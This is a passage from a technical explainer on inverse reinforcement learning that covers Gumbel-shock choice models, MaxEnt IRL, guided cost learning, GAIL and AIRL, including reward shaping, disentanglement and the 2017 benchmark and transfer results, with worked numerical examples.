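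The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. For a shock located at v, the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−(x − v))). If several independent shocks have locations v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability that all of them are below x is the product

exp(−e^(−x) × Σ exp vᵢ)

The best of several Gumbel-distributed options with locations vᵢ is also Gumbel-distributed, with location log Σ exp vᵢ. Its average value is this log-sum-exp, up to a constant. If each vᵢ is the value of an action, the log-sum-exp is the soft value V(s). A standard integral shows that the probability of each action being the best is the softmax of the action values.

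The entropy bonus is also the average shock of the action the agent chooses. Rawat and Rust show that, for shocks of unit scale, an action's shock averages −log π(a | s) on the occasions when the agent chooses it. In the toll example, where drivers pay on 30% of trips, the toll road's shock averages 1.20 on the trips that use it and the free road's averages 0.36 on the rest. The toll road's average is higher because drivers choose the less attractive road only when they have an unusually good reason. Averaged over all trips, the chosen road's shock is 0.61, which is the entropy of a 30–70 split.

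Kang proves that the two models give the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour under two *normalisations*, which are conventions for fixing quantities that choices cannot reveal:

- The scale of the shocks is 1, and so is the weight on entropy. A shock scale of σ corresponds to an entropy weight of σ. Only the ratio of reward to σ affects the choices.
- The shocks have a mean of zero. A standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577, so its location has to shift by −0.577. Without the shift, every value Q rises by the same constant, about 57 at γ = 0.99, and the policy does not change.

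The constant is harmless because Kang's agent goes on choosing forever. But on a trip that ends, with no shocks after arrival, an extra 0.577 at every junction would make routes with more junctions look better. A researcher who combines the two versions of the model has to check whether each includes the constant.

The equivalence also requires the shocks to be independent between actions and from one decision to the next. A driver who is late for a meeting breaks this assumption, because the same urgency affects every junction on the trip. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say that economists adopted it largely to keep the computation manageable. Methods that allow persistent shocks still require a lot of computation.

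### Noise in the agent or factors out of sight

Kang calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" when the data are records of states, actions and next states. As with the toll payers, more of these records cannot show whether people making a sequence of choices act at random or for unseen reasons.

The difference can reverse a decision about what would make the drivers better off, even with the same data and the same fitted weight. Suppose the city is considering closing the toll road, whose fitted reward is −0.85 relative to the free road. If the drivers who pay have good private reasons, closing it removes a useful option, for an average loss of ln(1 + e⁻⁰·⁸⁵) ≈ 0.36 per trip. If they pay by mistake, closing it prevents a loss of 0.85 on 30% of trips, for an average gain of 0.25 per trip.

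Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone values the entropy of a policy for its own sake. They point to Matějka and McKay (2015), where entropy represents the cost of gathering information about the options, although that paper covers a single choice rather than a sequence of choices.

The entropy bonus also fits mistakes poorly when people make a sequence of choices. Under the soft Bellman equation, a state with many options is worth more. That makes sense for someone who expects to have a good reason for picking one of them later, but someone who slips at random gains nothing from extra options. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, combines a softmax over actions with the ordinary Bellman equation, so future randomness adds no value. On a road map, it gives the same forecasts as the action-based model described earlier.

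Route data could distinguish Bayesian IRL from MCE IRL if the researcher already knew the rewards. When the rewards are unknown, the two models can fit the same trips with different rewards. Telling the models apart then requires information beyond the recorded choices, such as whether each driver was running late, or assumptions that restrict the possible rewards.

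## How AIRL replaces exact planning with a discriminator

Each gradient step in MaxEnt or MCE IRL needs the current model's feature expectations. These change whenever the weights change, so the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again after every step. This is feasible on a road map, but larger problems can be too hard to solve even once. AIRL grew out of several attempts to fit the same model without exact planning.

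### The cost of planning

Rawat and Rust estimate that one pass of the Bellman equation takes about |A| × |S|² operations, because the value of each action in each state is an average over every state that might come next. The Pittsburgh road network needs far fewer operations than this, because each road segment leads to only about three others.

Exact planning is much harder when states are made of continuous measurements. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are six numbers, and allowing each number 10 values gives a grid of 10⁶, or a million, states. With four actions, and if any state can follow any other, one pass takes 4 trillion operations. At γ = 0.99, each pass is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the remaining error, so cutting the error to a hundredth can take about 460 passes for each gradient step. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has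 14 numbers and therefore 10¹⁴ states, and storing one value per state would take about 800 terabytes.

Richard Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case when states are continuous, although it may be avoidable in problems with special structure.

Exact planning also requires known transition probabilities. A city map supplies them for route choice, but nobody has them for a robot arm picking up an object of unknown weight.

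### Neural rewards and sampled paths

A weighted sum of features can't represent a driver who avoids steep roads only in icy weather, unless somebody adds "steep and icy" as a feature by hand. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn such combinations from the data. The rest of the method barely changes. By the chain rule, the gradient is

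∇L(θ) = Σ [observed visits to s − expected visits to s] × ∇r(s)

with the sum running over states. In the toll example, the difference for the toll road starts at −0.2, so training adjusts the network to lower that road's reward. The expected visits still come from an exact backward and forward pass, which means that the gradient involves no approximation.

Wulfmeier and colleagues' method matched the best existing methods on a public benchmark and beat them on a new one in which the features interacted. They also used convolutional layers, the building blocks of image-recognition networks, to learn features directly from a map. That version works only when the states form a regular grid. Neural rewards reduced the work of designing features, but planning took as much computation as before.

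The next step was to stop computing the partition function exactly and estimate it from a sample of paths. If q is any distribution that gives every path some probability, then

Z = Σ exp(R(path)) = E[exp(R(path)) / q(path)]

where R(path) is the path's total reward and the average is over paths drawn from q. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that q produces some paths more often than others. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

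The estimate is correct on average for any such q, but it can be useless in practice if q is badly chosen. In the earlier network, three routes from A to B each have a reward of −2, so Z = 3e⁻² ≈ 0.41. If q takes each route a third of the time, every sampled path gives a ratio of exactly Z, so one path is enough. If q takes route 3 on 98% of trips and the others on 1% each, a batch of ten paths has an 82% chance of containing only route 3, which gives an estimate of 0.14. If one of the ten paths is route 1 and the other nine are route 3, the estimate is 1.48.

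The best q gives each path a probability proportional to exp(R(path)), which is the MaxEnt distribution itself. That is circular, because finding this distribution was the original problem. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dealt with the circularity by improving q and the reward together. (They write in terms of a *cost*, which is minus the reward.) Earlier sampling methods had kept q fixed, either spread evenly over paths or concentrated near the demonstrations. In guided cost learning, q is the distribution of rollouts from a policy, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

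1. Run the current policy and add its rollouts to a store of all rollouts so far.
2. Use the store to estimate Z, and update the reward to make the demonstrations more probable.
3. Update the policy to increase its expected reward plus its entropy, with a limit on how far one update can move it.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

At convergence, the policy in step 3 produces each path with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, as long as outcomes are deterministic and the policy is flexible enough. This makes it the ideal sampler for the current reward. Each round modestly improves the existing policy instead of solving the planning problem from scratch. The algorithm also needs no formula for the dynamics, because the rollouts come from running the real system.

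The gradient is still the average of ∇R over the demonstrations minus a weighted average of ∇R over the sampled paths, where each path's weight is proportional to exp(R(path))/q(path). Since the store holds rollouts from many past policies, q(path) is the path's average probability under those policies. Finn and colleagues showed that dropping the weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good cost functions.

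Finn and colleagues also found that with small batches the objective often grew without limit. If a demonstrated path is missing from the sample, the algorithm can improve the fit by raising that path's reward without increasing the estimate of Z. Adding the demonstrations to the sample fixes this, but requires assigning each demonstration a probability. They computed these probabilities from a simple Gaussian distribution fitted to the demonstrated paths.

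Guided cost learning worked on two real-robot tasks, one of which was placing a dish gently in a plate rack. It learned a neural network cost from human demonstrations. However, many neural network costs can fit a few demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues had to add two penalties to constrain the cost, one of which suits only tasks with a definite beginning and end. They also note that when a task is too complex for a good general cost, the policy trained alongside the cost can still be useful.

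### The adversarial game

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to generate realistic data such as images. The *generator* produces samples. The *discriminator* receives real and generated samples and outputs D, the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to classify samples more accurately and updating the generator so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its samples as real.

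Suppose a sample x has probability p(x) in the real data and q(x) under the generator, and the mixture is half and half. The discriminator's expected score at x is proportional to

p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), and so

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If x makes up 6% of the real data and 2% of the generator's output, the best D is 0.75. When the generator matches the data exactly, the best D is 1/2 for every sample.

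The generator can be trained from D in several ways. The original method trains it to lower log(1 − D), which provides little signal when its samples are easy to tell from real ones. At D = 0.001, a small change in the log-odds of being real changes log(1 − D) by only a thousandth as much. Training the generator to raise the log-odds themselves, log D − log(1 − D), gives a signal of constant strength however bad the samples are.

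In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that a GAN of a particular kind is the same algorithm as guided cost learning. The samples are whole paths, the real data are the demonstrations, and the generator is a policy. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q) from examples. Here the researcher can calculate q(path), the probability that the policy gives to a path, so the discriminator only has to learn p. Filling in the MaxEnt formula for p gives

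D(path) = p̂(path) / (p̂(path) + q(path)), where p̂(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

The log-odds are R(path) − log Z − log q(path). This is an ordinary classifier with R as its output and −log Z as an adjustable constant, except that it also subtracts log q(path).

Training this classifier fits the MaxEnt model. Setting the derivative of its loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E[exp(R(path)) / (½ p̂(path) + ½ q(path))]

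where the average is over an equal mixture of demonstrations and rollouts. That is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the demonstrations added to the sample and the current model supplying their probability. With this Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters is

−E[∇R over demonstrations] + (1/Z) E[exp(R(path)) ∇R(path) / (½ p̂(path) + ½ q(path))]

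which is minus the guided cost learning gradient, so lowering the classification loss raises the likelihood. The policy's side of the game matches as well. Averaged over rollouts, the log-odds are the expected reward plus the entropy of the paths, minus log Z. The policy can't change log Z, so raising the log-odds is the same as step 3 of guided cost learning.

Filling in q also gives the discriminator a fixed target. In an ordinary GAN, the best D for the sample above falls from 0.75 to 0.5 as the generator's share rises from 2% to 6%. In the structured version, the best D falls in the same way, but the best p̂ stays at 6%. Only q changes, and it does not have to be learned, so the best reward does not depend on how good the policy currently is.

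If the policy's probabilities are available, it can be trained directly to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, which is behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that adversarial training can do better when the policy is too simple to represent the data. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, but the policy can represent only one preferred angle with some spread. Maximum likelihood centres the policy on the obstacle and spreads it over both sides. An adversarially trained policy tends to pick one side, because a flexible discriminator can easily spot paths that hit the obstacle, but it may never learn the other way round.

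### GAIL and the missing reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) a few months before this equivalence was published. GAIL uses a discriminator with no special structure. Ho and Ermon argued that IRL is indirect and can be slow when only a policy is needed, because it requires inferring a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it. GAIL trains the policy directly, and they reported large gains over existing methods that also learn without a model of the dynamics.

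GAIL's discriminator classifies single pairs of a state and an action instead of whole paths. As *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the procedure, each round collects rollouts, takes one gradient step on the discriminator and then updates the policy. The policy update uses *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once, and includes a bonus for causal entropy. (The survey labels the policy's behaviour 1 and the demonstrator's 0, so its D is one minus the D used here.)

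Kang shows that, for a given policy, the best discriminator's expected score is −log 4 plus twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the demonstrator and the policy differ in how often they visit each state–action pair. When the frequencies are identical, the divergence is zero and the best discriminator outputs D = 1/2 everywhere, for a score of 2 log ½ = −log 4. Training the policy to lower the discriminator's score therefore brings its visits closer to the demonstrator's.

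The log-odds in GAIL are the log of the ratio between the demonstrator's visit frequency and the current policy's. A high value at some state and action means that the policy goes there too rarely compared with the demonstrator, and the value drops as soon as the policy goes there more often. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the log-odds are zero everywhere. If someone then closed a bridge and trained a new policy on the final discriminator, every action would have a reward of zero, so every route would be optimal, as in the earlier extreme case. Stopping the training early doesn't help, because the discriminator would then reflect the faults of one half-trained policy.

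### From paths to single transitions

The discriminator in the GAN equivalence contains a reward, but it classifies whole paths. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that nobody had reported implementing the equivalence. Their own implementation, *GAN-GCL*, learned poorly, which they attributed to the high variance of estimates based on whole paths.

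The log-odds of a path are a sum over its steps, so the variance builds up as the path gets longer. If each step contributes an independent error of about 0.1, the total error over 1,000 steps is typically about 3.2, which makes the ratio of probabilities wrong by a factor of about 24. A classifier of paths also has few examples to learn from, because fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps provide only 50 labelled paths but 50,000 labelled steps.

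AIRL therefore moves the structured discriminator from paths to single steps. The probability of a path under the MaxEnt model and its probability under the policy contain the same starting probabilities and the same dynamics. These cancel in the ratio, as Kang's derivation sets out, and leave

log-odds of a path = Σ [f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)] + constant

where f is the learned function that plays the part of the reward. Since the dynamics have cancelled, nobody needs to know them. Each step contributes f(s, a) − log π(a | s) to the total, and AIRL uses this contribution as the log-odds for a single transition. Solving for D gives

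D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The reward for the policy is the log-odds:

log D − log(1 − D) = log[exp f / (exp f + π)] − log[π / (exp f + π)] = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

(The background section of Fu and colleagues' paper prints this reward with its sign reversed, but the sign is correct in the algorithm and the proof.) Maximising the expected sum of this reward means maximising the expected total of f plus the policy's causal entropy. That is the objective behind the soft Bellman equation, so the policy update serves the same purpose as the backward pass of MCE IRL, but uses trial and error instead of a sweep over all states.

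Consider a junction where drivers turn left 60% of the time and the current policy turns left 20% of the time. Assume that both reach the junction equally often, and that nothing later in the trip depends on the turn. Of the left turns in an equal mixture of demonstrations and rollouts, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% come from the drivers. The best discriminator has D = 0.75, which in AIRL's formula requires exp f = 0.6. The policy's reward for turning left is

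log 0.75 − log 0.25 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

or equivalently ln 0.6 − ln 0.2. For a right turn, exp f = 0.4 and π = 0.8, so D is 1/3 and the reward is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. These rewards lead the policy to turn left more often.

When the policy reaches 60% left and 40% right, D is 1/2 for both turns and both rewards are zero, as in GAIL. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, AIRL's still contains f, which equals ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for left and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for right. At every state where the policy has matched the demonstrator, D = 1/2 requires exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), so f is the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this is the soft advantage.

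The soft advantage reflects both the demonstrator's reward and what each action leads to. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues' final version also lets f depend on the next state and splits f into a reward term and a shaping term.

### The training loop

AIRL needs a set of demonstrations, an environment or simulator to run policies in, and two sets of parameters, one for f and one for π. Both can start at arbitrary values. Training then repeats these steps:

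1. Run the current policy to collect rollouts.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression, labelling transitions from the demonstrations 1 and transitions from the rollouts 0. This changes only f. The value of π(a | s) comes straight from the policy.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for each transition in the rollouts.
4. Update the policy to increase its total reward. Any reinforcement learning method will do in principle, and Fu and colleagues used TRPO for their continuous control tasks.

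Step 2 raises f on demonstrated transitions and lowers it on the policy's transitions. The direction of each update is

E[(1 − D) ∇f over demonstrations] − E[D ∇f over rollouts]

so the transitions that the discriminator classifies worst have the most influence. At the junction, demonstrated left turns push f up with a strength of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the policy's left turns push it down with a strength of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The two balance, and f stays at ln 0.6. If exp f equals the policy's action probabilities everywhere, D is 1/2 everywhere and the update is half the difference between the average of ∇f over the demonstrations and its average over the rollouts. Apart from the factor of a half, that is the MCE IRL gradient with f as the reward.

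The 2017 experiments used small networks. The policy had two layers of 32 units, and on the continuous tasks the reward part of f was a linear function. Each policy update used 10,000 steps of experience on three of the four imitation benchmarks and 2,000 on the simplest. Fu and colleagues chose these settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best.

They also trained the discriminator on rollouts from the previous 20 rounds instead of only the latest one. As the policy improves, it stops making its early mistakes, and a discriminator trained only on recent rollouts can stop giving those mistakes low scores. The current policy isn't affected, but a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward would start by making those mistakes.

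AIRL doesn't list the states or solve for their values, so the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend directly on the size of a grid. But it needs fresh rollouts in every round, which Kang counts as a basic limitation because it rules out learning from a fixed record alone. A researcher with only GPS traces would first have to build a simulator of the roads.

### A local approximation

AIRL's single-step discriminator is a shortcut rather than a strict derivation from the classifier for whole paths. Its formula keeps only the part of the path's log-odds that belongs to the step itself, and Kang calls it a "local surrogate". Kang stresses that deriving the classification of one transition from the whole-path classifier would give a different formula. A correct classifier of single transitions would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to that transition.

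The earlier calculation assumed that the drivers and the policy reach the junction equally often. If drivers pass through it on 40% of trips and a half-trained policy on only 10%, the drivers turn left there on 24% of trips and the policy on 2%. The best D for a left turn is then 0.24/0.26 ≈ 0.92. AIRL's formula can produce that value only if exp f is 2.4, four times the drivers' actual probability of turning left. The factor of four is the ratio of visits to the junction, which f has to include because the formula has no separate term for it.

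During training, f therefore combines how the demonstrator acts in a state with how much more often the demonstrator reaches that state than the policy does. This helps imitation because it draws the policy towards states that demonstrators visit. However, the best reward is no longer guaranteed to be independent of the policy, as it was in the path version. The visit-frequency factor disappears only when the policy visits each state as often as the demonstrator does.

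Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL solves the MCE IRL problem by showing that the discriminator's gradient matches the MCE IRL gradient if the policy has already been optimised for the current f. The policy's rollouts can then stand in for the model's predictions. In the algorithm, the policy takes only one limited step per round, so it is always somewhat short of that optimum.

Random outcomes cause another problem, because AIRL starts from the model of paths that gave the gamble too high a probability in the previous section. With f equal to the payment, that model predicts that people gamble 79% of the time. AIRL's policy update uses the same f but maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, which produces a policy that gambles 50% of the time. More training cannot make the policy's paths match the path model.

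Kang, following a 2021 argument by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes the path model as myopic because it adds up scores one step at a time, while an agent that plans ahead values an action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. The two approaches agree when outcomes are deterministic.

### The 2017 imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues tested how well AIRL imitates on four simulated control tasks, all common benchmarks at the time. Pendulum requires balancing a pole, and the other three require moving a four-legged "ant", a swimmer or a two-legged "half-cheetah" forward. The demonstrator in each task was a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward, which the imitators never saw. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The scores are the true reward earned, averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

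| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| GAN-GCL (whole paths) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

AIRL scored higher than GAIL on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah and lower on Ant and Swimmer. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. The scores are averages of five runs with no measure of spread, which is not enough to rank one method above the other. Both methods came close to the demonstrator on most tasks, so there was little room for either to score much higher than the other.

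Fu and colleagues took the tie as evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that going through IRL is a less efficient way to imitate. This evidence is limited because the version of AIRL that tied with GAIL had a reward that could depend on the action as well as the state. At its optimum, the f in this version is the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, so the benchmark mostly compares two ways of matching a policy. When the reward could depend only on the state, AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah fell by half.

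The tasks also did little to test AIRL's assumptions. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward, and the imitators were trained and tested in the same environment, which Fu and colleagues compare to "testing on the training set".

The gap between whole paths and single transitions is much larger. GAN-GCL covered about 83% of the distance between a random policy and the demonstrator on Pendulum, but only about 35% on Ant. On Swimmer it did no better than the random policy, which scored −11.5. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole paths overfits easily and then gives the policy a poor signal.

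Every method in this comparison had the same number of samples, so the result does not show that learning from whole paths must fail. Guided cost learning also learned from whole paths and succeeded on a real robot, but it used techniques that GAN-GCL lacked, including penalties on the cost and a policy optimiser that fitted simple local models of the dynamics.

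## Which reward AIRL recovers and when it transfers

When AIRL's policy matches the demonstrator, the learned function f equals the soft advantage. This is enough to imitate the drivers, but f describes only what they did while the bridge was open. To recover a reward that still works after the bridge closes, AIRL has to separate the immediate reward from the value of future states.

### Shaping

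Suppose a city pays drivers 5 whenever they enter the centre and charges them 5 whenever they leave it. A driver who passes through gains nothing overall, and every route between the same two points changes in value by the same amount. The scheme therefore changes the reward for many individual roads without changing anyone's route.

This is an example of *shaping*. For any function Φ of states, the shaped reward is

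r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 5 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy. Kang gives a short proof for the soft-optimal policy. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try the solution Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for the shaped reward. Subtracting the same number from every action's value lowers their log-sum-exp by that number, so V̂(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

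r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The Φ(s′) terms cancel and leave Q̂, so the guess was correct. The new policy is exp(Q̂ − V̂) = exp(Q − V), the same as before.

Conversely, under known dynamics and a known discount factor, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

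The proof holds for any dynamics, so shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a new environment if the bonus depends on the actual next state. Shaping can change the optimal policy when an algorithm stores the shaped reward by action. For example, if a table assigns a reward of 5 to "turn left at the bank" because that turn used to lead into the centre, the turn keeps that reward after the city diverts the road.

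### The two doors

An unrestricted discriminator, whose f can be any function of state and action, learns a table of this kind. Writing π* for the demonstrator's policy, the soft advantage is

log π*(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

This is the true reward shaped with Φ = V and averaged over next states under the old dynamics. It already includes the long-term effects each action had under those dynamics, so an agent trained on it doesn't need to look ahead.

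Suppose a corridor has two doors. The left door leads to a room with a goal and the right door to an empty room, and the task ends after one step in either room. The goal has a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, everything else has a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes the left door with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Unrestricted AIRL learns a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the left door and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the right. Each room offers only one action, taken with probability 1, so the learned reward in both rooms is ln 1 = 0.

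In the same building, an agent trained on this reward behaves exactly like the demonstrator. If the rooms behind the doors swap places, the agent still goes left 90% of the time because the learned reward is attached to the doors. It then reaches the goal on only 10% of trips, which is worse than picking a door at random.

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it mixes what the demonstrator wants with the layout of the training environment. They define a *disentangled* reward as one that gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a chosen set.

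### Separating the reward from the shaping

The final version of AIRL restricts f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward and depends only on the state. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping. Training proceeds as before, except that each discriminator update adjusts both g and h. Afterwards, the researcher discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

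In the two-door building, g can equal the true reward, which is ln 9 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere. The function h can equal the soft value, which is ln 10 in the corridor, ln 9 in the goal room and 0 in the empty room. Then f is ln 9 − ln 10 = ln 0.9 for the left door and 0 − ln 10 = ln 0.1 for the right door, as the discriminator requires. After the swap, g is still ln 9 in the goal room, so an agent trained on g goes right 90% of the time.

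Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about restricting the reward to states:

- Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and an IRL method finds a state-only reward with the right optimal policy in one environment. If the dynamics of that environment satisfy a condition called *decomposability*, the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant and is disentangled for all dynamics.
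- A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

The proof of the second theorem moves a reward from a state to the action that leads there and then swaps the actions, as in the two-door example. This covers rewards that depend on the action, but the theorem as worded also rules out any dependence on the next state. That is too strong, because shaping based on the actual next state is harmless under any dynamics.

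A further result concerns AIRL itself. If outcomes are deterministic and f has reached the soft advantage, then

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Write Δ = h − V for the error in h. Rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) + r(s) − g(s)

The right-hand side is the same whichever action the agent takes, so Δ must have the same value in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two such states *linked*. The decomposability condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states, which makes Δ a constant c. Therefore g = r + (1 − γ)c, so AIRL has recovered the true reward up to a constant.

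### When the assumptions fail

Kang examines each assumption behind this result and concludes that the guarantee needs all of them.

The true reward has to depend only on the state. Suppose instead that both rooms are empty and the right door is heavy, with an effort penalty of ln 9. The demonstrator again goes left 90% of the time. A state-only g cannot assign the penalty to a door, so AIRL fits the same behaviour by making the left-hand room's reward ln 9 higher than the other's. After the rooms are swapped, an agent trained on g goes right 90% of the time, whereas the demonstrator would still avoid the heavy door. The unrestricted reward, which failed in the first building, would have been correct in this one. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so the researcher can choose between the two rewards only by assumption.

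Letting g depend on the action as well doesn't solve the problem. For any h, the choice g(s, a) = log π*(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s) fits the discriminator perfectly. Setting h to zero gives back the door rewards of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, but the classification loss is the same for every such split between g and h.

For AIRL to recover the reward, outcomes have to be deterministic. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal probability, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes each option half the time. At the saddle point, f must equal ln ½ for the gamble whether it wins or loses. So h must be the same after both outcomes, and AIRL then gives winning and losing the same reward.

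In other problems, no choice of g and h fits exactly. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads into the same traffic jam. The function f depends only on the current and next states, so it has the same value for both roads, even if the demonstrator strongly prefers one.

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced h(s′) with its average over next states, as predicted by a learned model of the dynamics. According to Kang, this makes an exact fit possible, up to errors in the model, but still doesn't identify the reward. With this change, payoffs of ±2 and ±200 fit the gamble equally well, because both average to 0.

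Identifying the reward would require what Kang calls *completeness*, which means that the actions' outcome probabilities differ in enough ways that only a constant Δ has the same average under every action. Decomposability is a weaker condition. If the agent faces the same gamble again after every outcome, the three outcome states are all linked, as decomposability requires, but the stakes remain unknown. Fu and colleagues also state their first theorem for random outcomes, but they prove it by inferring equal values from equal averages, and this example shows that the inference can fail.

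Even with deterministic outcomes, the states must be suitably linked for the learned reward to transfer. Suppose both rooms in the first building lead back to the corridor instead of ending the task. The agent then alternates between the corridor and a room, so no state leads to both the corridor and a room in one step. Ignoring discounting, AIRL could add 3 to the reward of each room and subtract 3 from the corridor without changing the behaviour, because the two changes cancel. Now suppose that a new building lets the agent stay in the empty room. Staying there has a learned reward of 3 per step, while going back and forth to the goal averages about 1.1. The agent would settle in the empty room, even though its true reward is zero. Fu and colleagues note that the training environment meets the linking condition if the agent can stay put in every state and can reach every state from every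 other.

The data must also cover the relevant states. Kang points out that the equations don't constrain h in states that never appear as next states in the data, or g in states with no recorded move. If neither the drivers nor the policy used a street before the bridge closed, the learned reward for that street is only an extrapolation.

Finally, training has to reach the exact saddle point. In the earlier example, drivers reached a junction four times as often as a half-trained policy did, and f included that factor of four. Splitting such an f into g and h passes the error on to them.

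Even at the saddle point, AIRL has learned only the demonstrator's action probabilities, which, as Kang observes, econometricians estimate directly. In the two-door building, you could find them by counting how often the demonstrator uses each door. Recovering a reward from these probabilities depends on the assumptions about g and the environment.

### The 2017 transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. They began with small problems that had 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 otherwise. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on the recovered reward after the transition probabilities were redrawn did as well as one trained on the true reward. When g could also depend on the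 action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

The transitions in these problems are random, so the deterministic proof doesn't cover them, but they are a favourable case for identification. Requiring Δ to have the same average under all four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values. With randomly drawn transition probabilities, only a constant Δ is likely to satisfy them all. Problems with few actions or very regular dynamics may be less favourable.

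In the next test, an agent had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional maze after a wall had moved. In training, the agent went round the left of the wall, but now it had to go round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old route, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. After AIRL had learned a reward from the simulated ant running forwards, they shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, so copying the old gait no longer worked. As in the imitation benchmarks, the scores are averages over five runs without a measure of spread, and higher is better.

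| What was transferred | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues report that ants trained with the alternative methods didn't move forwards at all. This is good evidence that AIRL recovered something about the goal of the task. But the ant scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward, which is hard to reconcile with their general description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal".

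The two versions of AIRL used the same training method but differed in whether the reward could depend on the action, and only the version with a state-only reward transferred. This comparison is more informative about transfer than the one with GAN-GCL, the method that classifies whole paths, because GAN-GCL had already performed poorly on the original ant task.

### The environment or the optimiser

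Several later studies reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the environment is rarely to blame. They propose replacing decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. Let I be the identity matrix. If the matrix P − I has a rank of one less than the number of states, they argue, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant as γ approaches 1. (The rank is the number of independent equations that the matrix contains.)

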